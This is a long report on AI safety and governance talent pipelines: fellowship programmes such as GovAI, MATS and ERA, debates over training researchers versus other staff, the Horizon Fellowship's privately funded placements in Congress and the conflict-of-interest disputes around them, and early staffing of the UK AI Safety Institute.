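A better test would compare applicants who scored just above the line for admission with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be almost equally able, so if far more of the first group are working in the field 18 months later, the programme is the likely reason. Thomas-Walters (2026) proposed this design, known as regression discontinuity, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* Researchers could find most of the outcomes on public profiles. She also audited 17 programmes, including ERA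 and the mentorship programme MATS but not GovAI, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other similar group.

If 60% of the people GovAI accepted had governance jobs a year later, compared with 40% of those it narrowly turned down, the fellowship would account for 20 governance jobs in a class of 100. One cohort is too small for a reliable estimate, so Thomas-Walters suggests pooling data from several programmes. The programmes would also need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their scores.

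Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it doesn't claim every hire depended on the programme. Another reply in defence of MATS was that fellows shouldn't be chosen at random, because very powerful AI may be only a few years away and even slightly weaker fellows would be a serious loss. That is a reasonable argument against a randomised trial, but not against comparing fellows' careers with those of applicants a programme has already rejected. GovAI now has a database of its alumni's careers, which would supply half of that comparison.

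### How the neighbouring programmes fit together

GovAI's terms are fairly generous. Dennis spent eight weeks at ERA, and the ten-week fellowship near Harvard Yard advertised $8,000 with free housing. MATS is larger, though most of its fellows do technical research. It takes about 120 fellows per cohort, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of its applicants and alumni.

People often take part in more than one of these programmes. For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Chris Clay reviewed more than 600 public profiles of people from nine fellowships, including some who were still fellows at the time.

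| Programme | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS (all subjects) | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |

ERA appears to come earlier in people's careers than GovAI or MATS, since twice as many of its fellows did another programme after it as before it. There are too few IAPS profiles to draw any conclusion. Clay counted 13 links between GovAI and ERA and nine between GovAI and IAPS. IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* lists Hamish Low, a GovAI summer fellow, and Maria Kostylew, who was already managing governance research at MATS when she joined.

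Clay thought it inefficient that a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship. Others saw no problem, since some people need six months of paid training rather than three.

### Too many researchers?

Clay (2025) argued in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* that the field trains people for the wrong jobs. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety, in which he included governance. Only three were for people who didn't want to do research, and none of those accepted more than 2% of applicants. Yet a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism had found that the most valuable skills to recruit were leadership, policy expertise and media engagement. Clay had talked to many people who run organisations in the field, and most agreed with him.

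Clay thought the programmes kept the imbalance going. They filter out people who are good but not outstanding at research, some of whom would be outstanding at advocacy or government work. They teach newcomers that research is the respectable choice, so thousands apply for fellowships while few write to an organisation and offer to do something else. They also give researchers an advantage when they later apply for other jobs. If a manager from a technology company competed for a management post against a researcher who had been through MATS, Clay expected many employers to see the researcher as more committed to the cause, even if the manager had given money and started a local group.

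The argument about filtering depends on how strongly research and advocacy skills are correlated. Suppose that both follow a bell curve among applicants, with a correlation of 0.3. The average advocacy ability of the top 5% at research would then be at about the 73rd percentile, compared with about the 98th for the top 5% at advocacy. With a correlation of 0.7, the researchers' average would be at about the 93rd percentile, and the filter would do much less harm. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation, and Clay had only medium to low confidence in this part of his case.

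One commenter with a lot of hiring experience disagreed with Clay about the two candidates and would choose the researcher, saying it is easier to teach a researcher to manage people than to teach a manager enough about the technology to decide which projects matter. The commenter had also hired several people who looked less committed to effective altruism than either of Clay's candidates. A former civil servant agreed, and described teaching mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruist organisation, who all dropped out of the lessons.

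Their objection is strong for someone who directs technical research, but much weaker for a press officer, an accountant or an events manager, who can do the job well without the mathematics. The experienced recruiter also pointed out that people were already working hard to train government and policy experts. The shortage in policy may therefore be less severe than the one in management and communications.

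Other replies explained that few programmes train people in operations, the work of running an organisation, because employers are reluctant to take beginners. A beginner who mishandles the payroll can do real damage, while a weak research paper usually wastes only a mentor's time. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek that found the field short of senior mentors, experienced operators, grantmakers and people who can build new programmes. A three-month fellowship can't replace ten years' experience, so the field will have to recruit many of these people from other professions.

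Żurek also estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programmes in 2026, while 80,000 Hours counts only a few thousand people working in the field. GovAI had 17 researchers at the end of 2025 and hoped to expand the team by 25 to 50% in 2026, or about four to eight posts, while training around 100 fellows. Most fellows therefore have to find work elsewhere, at organisations that may also be getting applications from MATS, ERA and IAPS fellows.

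The two shortages are connected because employers who lack managers can't supervise more junior staff, as Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours has said. A good manager could therefore create openings for several researchers. This seems a better reason to train or recruit managers than the leaders' survey, which covered only 25 people.

### GovAI's Applied Track

GovAI has accepted part of the criticism. In its 2025 report, it described "urgent demand" for people who don't do research, and in summer 2026 it tried out an Applied Track in London for people who have worked in communications, advocacy, events, fundraising, operations or managing research and other programmes. They get the same seminars and contacts as the researchers. Researchers who want to change direction can apply too.

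GovAI has changed the design of the Applied Track since first advertising it. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* invited fellows to carry out projects of their own choice, but the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* says that GovAI or its partners propose the projects. Organisations that had submitted projects for the summer included the AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Fellows have organised a series of events, planned an organisation's publicity, designed a course for policymakers and written memos on current policy. They receive the same £12,000 as the researchers.

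Having employers propose the work is a sensible way to address their fear of beginners, because an organisation can see how a person handles a real task before offering them a job, while GovAI pays the salary. The track suits Clay's imaginary manager very well. It does less for someone like Clay, because GovAI expects the best candidates to have relevant professional experience already, and he had recently finished a pre-university fellowship when he began applying.

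GovAI also runs the Policy Program, a twelve-week remote course for people who can't leave a job or a degree. Sixteen people completed it in 2025. GovAI planned two more rounds for 2026, the second for congressional and executive branch staff and think tank researchers, who already have the policy jobs that many fellows want.

### What applicants give up

Clay wrote partly from experience. He had completed the Non-Trivial Fellowship, a selective programme for people who haven't yet started university, and general effective altruism resources had led him to think the next stage would be fairly easy to reach. He spent the next six months reading 80,000 Hours, worrying about which problem to choose and applying for "fellowship after fellowship without success".

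His experience must be common. Clay put the acceptance rate of research fellowships below 5%. A person who applies to ten programmes with a 5% chance at each has a 60% chance of being rejected by all of them, if the decisions are independent. With a 2% chance at each, that rises to 82%. For most people the real chance of ten rejections is probably higher, since the programmes look for similar things and a candidate rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by the next.

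If each unsuccessful application to GovAI in 2025 took three hours, those applications took about 54,000 hours in total, or 30 years of full-time work. GovAI reduces this burden by asking for little at first and paying applicants to take the longer test, an approach other employers could copy.

Some people in the field use the fishing term "bycatch" for the capable people whom the programmes attract and then turn away. Clay disliked the word. He estimated that the fellowships together receive more applications in a year than there are people working in AI safety, and thought it "crazy" that such a neglected field didn't try to use more of the applicants. When he raised this, one person told him that there wasn't space for everyone and that the rest could earn to give. That may be right about the number of jobs, but it offers little help to a student who has spent a year preparing for one.

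Another commenter gave Clay more practical advice. They suggested that a newcomer take an introductory course, apply to the paid fellowships in case one accepts them, do a less competitive unpaid project, and then apply to the paid ones again. But a second reader said that SPAR, one of the unpaid programmes the first had recommended, was no longer less competitive than the paid fellowships. This route also requires months of unpaid work, which is easier for a student with support from home than for someone paying rent.

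Experienced people face other obstacles. In the comments on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a reader named Juliana reported that several people had heard the criticism "too rigid and rule-bound" when they talked about moving into the field. Other commenters complained that many employers wanted a start-up background and overlooked the same skills in people from elsewhere. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* blames the market, not the candidates, for the failure to match skilled people with roles. Better matching would help career changers, but it can do little for most junior researchers while they so greatly outnumber the posts.

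Successful applicants still face the risks of a short contract. A winter fellow might leave a permanent job and move to London for a twelve-week post. GovAI takes about three months to choose its fellows, and a fellow whose next employer takes as long to hire would have to apply in the first week to avoid a gap in pay. People who need a visa must also stay in the country where they applied for it while they wait for it. GovAI can sometimes make other arrangements for senior candidates, who are the most likely to have a mortgage or children at school.

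A rejection is weak evidence about a person's ability, especially late in the process. Thomas-Walters describes a senior researcher who reviewed early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who had since done best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

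## The Horizon Fellowship and the dispute over privately paid staff in Congress

Horizon fellows work in the same offices as officials, unlike GovAI's fellows, who mostly write for them. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit in Washington, trains specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, then pays them to work full-time in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank for up to two years. The host gets an extra staff member for free. Critics object because some of the money comes from donors with strong views on what AI policy should be.

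### From application to a desk in Washington

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints Horizon's notice for the 2027 cohort, which has three levels. Junior fellows typically have less than three years of full-time work experience and no doctorate. Fellows have at least three years of relevant experience or a doctorate. Senior fellows, a level Horizon added for 2027, have at least twelve years of experience, including a good deal of leadership.

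Applicants choose between the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. Junior fellows can only go to think tanks, so Horizon does not place new graduates directly in Congress. Applicants need some expertise in their technology, which they can show through a job, coursework, research or serious private study, but they don't need policy experience. They must be able to start by August 2027 and, as Rutgers notes in its listing, already have the right to work in the United States.

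Applications closed on 30 August 2026. Horizon asks candidates for written answers, interviews them, checks their references and pays them to complete a short work test. It planned to make most of its offers by the end of November.

Training runs from January to March, remotely and part-time, so fellows can keep their jobs or finish their degrees. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in the field. An earlier round required about seven to ten hours a week.

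Matching takes place in April and May. Each fellow decides which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps with interview practice. The offices decide whom to take and then direct the fellows' work. Horizon says that nearly every fellow finds a host and that most get several offers.

Host offices do not have to pay the fellows, so a high matching rate is weaker evidence of the fellows' quality than it would be if they did. Congress also plainly wants more technical staff than it employs. Before its first round, Open Philanthropy noted that TechCongress, an older programme, had received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020, and that 100 offices had wanted one of the 30 congressional fellows offered by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in 2019.

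Salaries have risen, most steeply for 2027. The table draws on Horizon's latest notice, Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, and the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* listing on effective altruism's opportunities board.

| Cohort | Fellow | Junior fellow | Extra for health care or benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $105,000 | $70,000 | $15,000 |
| 2026 | $113,000 | $75,000 | $15,000 |
| 2027 | $130,000 | $78,000 | $17,000 |

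Senior fellows start at $190,000. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, argued in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that the pay shouldn't be so high that it attracts people who would later refuse a government salary. The new scale may conflict with that principle, because junior aides in Congress typically earn well under $100,000, and a fellow on $130,000 who wants to stay in the same office could face a large pay cut.

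Junior fellows start with a six-month term and other fellows with a twelve-month term, which the fellow and host can agree to renew. Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, including at the State Department and the Department of War. Horizon also runs a faster programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, for people who have policy experience and could start in an executive branch office almost immediately.

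### A project that began inside Open Philanthropy

Zwetsloot had the idea in 2019, while hiring for CSET, the Georgetown think tank. He kept meeting people who understood the technology but had never worked in policy. Hiring them felt risky, and it was often easier to teach a policy specialist the basics of AI. He wanted to send the technical people somewhere to learn about policy, but found few programmes that would accept them. He had never run a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to host a trial.

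The trial was called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. The 2021 call for applicants, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, said it was meant to enlarge the community working on the overlap between American policy and the funder's "longtermism-motivated work". The organisers looked for the right seniority, expertise, aptitude for policy work and "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". Applicants had to write a short statement on how their plans fitted the funder's goals. The organisers gave more weight to communication and personality than to knowledge, because they thought it was easier to teach someone how committees work than to change how that person deals with colleagues.

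Open Philanthropy (2022) records $2,869,940 for the first cohort of 15, or about $191,000 a person, including the cost of running the programme. Ten of the fellows went to think tanks and other nonprofits, such as Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment and the Center for Democracy and Technology, and three went to executive agencies. Only two went to Congress, one to Senator Martin Heinrich's office and one to a Senate Commerce subcommittee, though critics came to see the programme as a way into Congress.

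When the second round opened in 2022, the call asked for alignment with the funder's priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks, and no longer used the word "longtermist". Horizon then became a separate organisation and took over the fellowship. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* reports more than 85 fellows and alumni by summer 2025. A year later, Horizon counted more than 100, or about 20 per cohort.

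Horizon's income is larger than its early grant suggests. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of American tax filings, lists $30.1 million in gifts from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million of that in 2023. Another $17.4 million came through three donor-advised funds, which let people give to charity without being named in the filings. Some of that may also be Moskovitz's money, since Open Philanthropy has made grants through one of the three, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

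So at least 39% of the recorded money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, and the filings don't give an upper limit. Horizon named the Maurice Amado Foundation as another supporter in 2023, but it gave only $25,000 over two years. This is weak evidence that Horizon's funding is diverse, though the undisclosed donors might make it so. Horizon says it takes no money from companies or governments, according to the grants directory fundsforNGOs.

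Horizon is EA-funded and partly EA-staffed. Its co-executive director Joan Gass used to be managing director of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Horizon's notice for 2027 does not mention effective altruism, longtermism or catastrophic risk.

### Founders Pledge's evaluation

The most favourable outside assessment is *Horizon Institute for Public Service* by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving. It recommended Horizon as one of the best giving opportunities in its area. Founders Pledge's researchers interviewed several current and former fellows and people who work in American policy. By then Horizon had placed more than 50 people, every fellow had found a host, and everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service.

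All the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue. The organization still thought it was too early to judge confidently how the fellowship changes careers.

That caution is right, and time alone won't remove the difficulty. Horizon selects people who want policy careers, so most of them should end up in one if the selection works at all. Thomas-Walters proposed comparing research fellows with narrowly rejected applicants. The same comparison would suit Horizon well, because its alumni's jobs are easy to look up. The interviews reached only a few people, presumably ones Horizon could put in touch with a potential donor's adviser.

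Horizon has one advantage over a headhunter because its fellows are more likely to add work that their offices would have gone without, whatever the fellows would have done with their own careers. When 80,000 Hours finds someone for a vacancy, the employer might have hired another good candidate. A congressional office usually doesn't give up a paid post to take a Horizon fellow, and without the fellow it might have had nobody who knew the subject.

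### Who may pay a public office's staff

Outside pay is legal in both Congress and the agencies, but the rules differ. Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, attributed both arrangements to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The act does cover federal agencies, letting them borrow people from universities, state and local governments and certain nonprofits, usually for up to two years at first, while the lender keeps paying some or all of the salary. Most of the ethics laws for federal employees apply to the borrowed person, including one that makes it a crime to take part in a contract, investigation or similar matter in which the person or their employer has a financial interest.

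The act was written for agencies, not for the offices of senators and representatives, so it does little to explain the fellows in Congress. The House and Senate each have their own rules, which bar members from running their offices on private money but allow fellowships meant to educate the fellow. An outsider who works full-time in the Senate for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow its code of conduct, and their supervisor must report who pays them and how much. Under House guidance, offices should not give a fellow duties that benefit the sponsor, apart from what the fellow learns.

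Open Philanthropy's wish to prevent catastrophes isn't a financial interest, so the criminal law on conflicts of interest in agencies wouldn't cover it. The House guidance is broader, and a donor that wants an AI law arguably benefits when its fellow helps write one. But that reading would also bar a health foundation's fellows from working on health bills, and Congress has taken fellows from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, for decades.

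### What Politico reported

Politico published its story in October 2023, while senators were deciding how to regulate AI. Politico found Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity for Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators whom the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on most for AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed government licences for advanced AI with Senator Josh Hawley, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows were at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, and at think tanks including RAND and CSET. Photographs from a closed Senate meeting with technology executives that September showed at least two fellows in the room.

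The first complaint was that the fellows would lead Congress to ignore the harms AI already causes. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, thought a preoccupation with extinction would distract lawmakers from systems that discriminate, spread misinformation, infringe copyright and invade privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress might not deal with both because it has little time for technology and may get only one chance to legislate before it moves on.

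His argument is good if Congress would pass only one law, but Politico didn't show that the fellows were trying to use that law to address extinction risk. Horizon does recruit mainly in AI and biotechnology, the two technologies that longtermists worry about most. But Zwetsloot described fellows who worked on auditing AI for equity, on technology infrastructure in Africa and on biotechnology research in Russia. The Center for Democracy and Technology, where one of the first fellows went, is best known for work on privacy and civil liberties. An AI specialist in a senator's office will also deal with whatever the senator cares about that week.

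The second complaint was about conflicts of interest. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, argued that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has policy interests, or draft bills or teach lawmakers about subjects on which their backers could gain. Open Philanthropy's page for applicants had listed "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues" among the duties of congressional fellows. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that only appeared independent.

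Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship didn't pursue particular policy goals, direct people to particular offices, or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. He said its fellows disagreed about those risks. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows even while Horizon's founders were working as its consultants. Both men pointed out that other groups pay for technology fellows in Congress.

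Zwetsloot's denial may well have been accurate for Horizon in 2023, but it doesn't fit the fellowship's first year, when the public call made alignment with longtermist interests a criterion. Politico found a milder version of this criterion in a document from August 2022, which said the programme would consider people who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks but did not expect "any particular worldview or affiliation". Levine's statement is harder to assess because, even if everyone who read the applications worked for Horizon, they were applying Open Philanthropy's criteria.

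Horizon's fundraising policy has the same limit. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from anyone who seems to want a specific policy result. That would stop a donor from buying a vote on a bill, but it would still let a donor pay for specialists in the two risks the donor fears most and trust them to reach sensible conclusions. Open Philanthropy also did this with Jason Matheny at RAND.

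Most of the congressional offices said their own staff were in charge. Heinrich's spokesperson said the fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's fellow focused on biotechnology and had little to do with AI. The Senate Commerce Committee had hired its fellow. Blumenthal's office said he made his own decisions, but wouldn't say whether the fellow from OpenAI was working on his licensing plan.

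### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Raji objected that licences would entrench the leading companies. This is an argument about regulatory capture, in which companies get rules that serve them instead of the public, and it doesn't require showing that anyone had bad motives.

If a licence cost every developer $5 million a year in tests, lawyers and security staff, it would take 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $5 billion a year and 10% of the budget of one that spends $50 million. A flat rule like this would have the effect Raji feared.

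Levine answered that the rules under discussion would apply only to the most powerful models. If they covered only companies spending at least $100 million, the $50 million company would pay nothing, which would help it compete with larger rivals. But a company that had just grown past $100 million would pay 5% of its budget, fifty times the leader's share. On these invented figures, Levine is right that the rules would spare start-ups and university researchers, but they would still disadvantage the few companies that might soon overtake OpenAI, as Raji argued.

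How much that harm matters depends on what the licence prevents, so the disagreement about capture rests on the disagreement about risk. People accept that the cost of approving a new drug favours large drug companies, because selling unapproved drugs would be worse. Someone who expects advanced AI to be dangerous can likewise accept Raji's economics and still want licences. Someone who thinks the danger is science fiction would expect licences to create a monopoly without preventing any harm.

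The argument also depends on a link between the fellows and the licensing plan, which Politico didn't establish. Jeff Alstott, who circulated a licensing proposal that spring, worked for the think tank RAND and was not a Horizon fellow. Matheny openly recommended licensing to Congress. Blumenthal and Hawley could have got the idea from either of them, or from Sam Altman, who had asked the Senate in person to require licences. Their plan has not become law.

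### Export controls and the 2025 report

Two years later, the dispute had shifted to computer chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* examined fellows' work on export controls, which limit the sale of the most advanced chips to China. Many effective altruists support these controls because they fear what China's military would do with powerful AI and doubt that Chinese developers would be careful.

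The newspaper used Horizon's own profiles of its fellows. One fellow had supported export controls while at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another, a data scientist at the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, had researched whether export controls could reduce risks from the combination of AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government.

The most suggestive case involved Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had a Horizon fellow in his office. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying the best chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version that December. While the fellow was there, Banks's office had also written letters with Elizabeth Warren's office about Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office didn't answer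 when the Washington Examiner asked if the fellow had helped with the GAIN AI Act.

The link to the AI companies is more direct here than it was for licences, because the American customers given priority would have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has also argued publicly for strict controls. But Altman has said that American companies weren't short of advanced chips at the time, which would make priority of little value. Republicans who worry about China also had little need for a fellow to suggest a bill against selling chips to it.

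Horizon repeated that it takes no policy positions and that the host directs the work. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that the fellows disagree about export controls and that some are sceptical of effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. The report also listed nine placements with Republicans in Congress, six with Democrats, and one at the conservative Heritage Foundation. These placements don't look partisan, although both parties include people who worry about AI, and a sponsor seeking influence would want it in both.

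### Can anyone trace a policy to a fellow?

The examples below show what fellows did, according to published accounts. Two are from TechCongress, which places technologists only in Congress, and are included for comparison. Both come from Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*.

| Office | Programme | The fellow's work | Known link to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Health and Human Services | Horizon | Helped to run a scheme for free COVID tests and masks | Direct, but nothing to do with AI |
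| Senate Commerce Committee | Horizon | Worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act | The fellow's share is unclear |
| House Foreign Affairs Committee | Horizon | Supported export controls | No particular measure named |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Horizon | Researched export controls | No particular rule named |
| Senator Blumenthal | Horizon | The office wouldn't say | None established |
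| Senator Banks | Horizon | The office didn't reply | None established |
| Speaker of the House | TechCongress | Worked on a broadband bill and helped to write an antitrust report | Direct, for the report |
| Senate Small Business Committee | TechCongress | Helped to draft proposals for renewing a research programme | Direct, for the proposals |

Nobody has publicly traced an AI law or rule to a Horizon fellow. This is weak evidence that the fellows have no influence, because congressional offices have good reason to credit the member for an aide's work. But it does mean the claim that they captured AI policy remains unproven.

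Horizon's supporters are in a slightly awkward position. Founders Pledge recommends the fellowship because better-informed staff should lead to better policy, so donors must expect the fellows to make some difference to what Congress does. But when reporters ask about influence, Horizon and the host offices stress how little of the agenda the fellows control. Both can be true, because a good adviser can change what an office thinks about a subject without choosing the subject. Offices employ experts for that kind of influence, so the objection has to be to who pays the experts or who chose them.

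Someone could study the question more systematically by comparing offices that got a fellow with offices that wanted one but didn't get one. There would be many offices in the second group if demand is similar to what TechCongress and AAAS saw. The comparison would need to account for offices' earlier interests, because fellows choose offices that already work on their subject. Heinrich, for instance, helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before his fellow arrived.

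Horizon probably still has too few host offices for a count of their bills to show whether fellows influence legislation. If one comparable office in ten introduces a bill on catastrophic AI risk, and having a fellow doubles that chance, fifteen host offices would produce three such bills on average instead of 1.5. But if fellows had no effect, there would still be about an 18% chance of three or more bills, so a researcher who found three couldn't conclude much. Interviews with former aides, or drafts and emails that an office chose to release, would be more informative.

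### TechCongress, AAAS and company money

Congress had privately paid technologists long before Horizon. Travis Moore worked for a Democratic congressman for six years and kept running into technical questions that nobody around him could answer. He later modelled TechCongress on the Robert Wood Johnson fellowships. By early 2026, TechCongress had made 140 placements and had just sent another 16 fellows to offices in both parties. Two-thirds of its alumni go on to public service or nonprofits.

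That is lower than Horizon's figure of over 90%, but the two figures measure different things. Horizon counts everyone with a full-time job in policy, and many of its fellows start at think tanks, where they may stay in policy by remaining in the same job. TechCongress recruits people from technology companies, who can earn far more by going back.

A TechCongress fellowship can also change an outsider's agenda. Victoria Houed applied in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection, and the programme placed her with the Speaker of the House. She told Roll Call that rank, committee and length of service counted for more there than good ideas. If her experience is typical, a new fellow with a plan to prevent an AI catastrophe would first have to persuade people at several levels.

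AAAS has run science fellowships since the 1970s, and scientific societies sponsor many of its fellows in Congress. Those societies also lobby, usually for research money. Stretton's rule against working on a sponsor's interests would therefore disqualify many of the fellows nobody complains about.

Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped to pay for six AI fellows in the Senate through AAAS, including in Heinrich's and Rounds's offices. Those companies could gain or lose billions of dollars from the laws under discussion, which is a much plainer conflict of interest than a philanthropist's worries about extinction. The pooled fund at AAAS, an old scientific society, puts some distance between the companies and the fellows, but Horizon also puts some between Moskovitz and its fellows. Anyone who objects to Horizon because of its funding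 should object more strongly to the company-funded fellows.

The ideological objection applies more strongly to Open Philanthropy than to the five companies and AAAS. Open Philanthropy advertised in 2021 for people who shared its outlook, which AAAS did not do for the companies, and the companies compete with one another and probably wanted different laws. Raji told Politico that civil rights groups concerned with AI couldn't match the network around Open Philanthropy because it was so much more organised and homogeneous. The Algorithmic Justice League, the American Civil Liberties Union and others had held their own briefing in Congress that September, but an afternoon's briefing gives a group far less time there than a year-long fellowship.

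The programmes are not fully separate either. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, another summary of tax filings, shows that Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. Levine and Zwetsloot cited these two as evidence that Horizon's practice was normal. The practice does predate Horizon, as they said, but Horizon's money now helps pay for it elsewhere. The sums are small compared with Horizon's budget, and there is no sign that they came with conditions.

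### What fuller disclosure would add

Horizon publishes its fellows' names and hosts, so a determined reporter can find out who works where, as Politico did. TechCongress's *Where They're Serving* also lists the subjects each 2022 fellow worked on. One worked for Senator Alex Padilla on digital platforms, data privacy and intellectual property, and another worked for Senator Bill Cassidy on health data. If Horizon had published a similar line for each fellow, it would have answered the question that Blumenthal's office refused to answer, without revealing anything confidential about a bill.

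Horizon's donors are harder to identify. A Senate supervisor reporting who pays a fellow would presumably name Horizon, whose tax filings show that more than half of its money comes from donor-advised funds. Zwetsloot wouldn't tell Politico what share still came from Open Philanthropy. Horizon could publish the names of everyone who gives more than, say, $100,000, and decline gifts from people who insist on secrecy. It would lose some money, but it asks Congress to trust that its donors span the political spectrum, and nobody outside can currently check this.

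Horizon could also ask fellows who come from AI companies to declare any shares or options they still own in those companies, and not to work on bills that would affect their value. Politico did not report whether Blumenthal's fellow had kept a stake in OpenAI. A fellow with a stake would have stood to gain personally from a favourable law, unlike Moskovitz, who had promised to give away his returns from Anthropic.

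## Staffing the AI safety institutes in London and Washington

Governments can also hire AI specialists directly, using tax money. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge of the British government's new AI taskforce in June 2023, he found that the science and technology department, with about 1,500 civil servants, employed only one researcher who worked on the most advanced models. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his doctorate to join that April.

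### From one researcher to an institute

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted a team that could test advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral body had to run these tests because the companies would otherwise be assessing their own models. After 11 weeks, Hogarth reported a research team with more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI. Seven weeks later, in its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put the total at 150 years.

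Combined years of experience are an odd measure, because 50 years could mean ten people with five years each or 25 people with two. Later figures were headcounts. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and its *Third progress report* counted 23 new researchers since October. The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, had a team of over 30 during 2024.

Hogarth found the hardest part of the job was persuading leading researchers to join the government. AI companies paid far more and offered more prestige. According to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, the Taskforce answered, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission".

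That pitch was probably the only one available, but it affects who applies. A researcher who takes a large pay cut to test models for catastrophic dangers is more likely than most to have already worried about those dangers, and effective altruism had spent years encouraging people to worry about them. Some overlap between the institute's staff and the movement's programmes would therefore exist even if the people hiring had never heard of the movement or its programmes. Former GovAI fellows work at the institute, as does at least one recipient of a Coefficient Giving career grant.

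### Who got the senior posts in London

Officials and political advisers have run the organisation, while people from universities and AI companies have led its research.

| Person | Post | Earlier affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Ollie Ilott | First director of the Taskforce | The prime minister's private office |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | University of Oxford |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | University of Oxford |
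| Geoffrey Irving | Research director | Google DeepMind |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | OpenAI, and before that GovAI |
| Henry de Zoete | Director in 2026, with Nate Burnikell | Adviser to Sunak on AI |

Leung is the clearest link between the institutes and this route into AI governance. She worked at GovAI when it was at Oxford, and on governance at OpenAI, before joining the Taskforce in autumn 2023. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, reported that she was also the prime minister's AI adviser. That September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her appointment as vice-chair and a role giving security advice to the government's AI Taskforce, which is separate from the one Hogarth led.

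Nobody else in the table has a comparable published tie to GovAI. An interim director appointed in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. De Zoete and Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the institute's directors.

### The charge that effective altruists shaped Sunak's policy

In September 2023 Politico reported that people connected with effective altruism were shaping Sunak's AI plans. The Taskforce's list of partners gives the claim some support. Hogarth announced work with six outside organisations, and at least three of them (Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and RAND) had received funding from Open Philanthropy. The RAND team included Jeff Alstott, who had circulated a licensing proposal in Washington that spring. Some of the Taskforce's researchers had also worked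 at Redwood or the Center for AI Safety.

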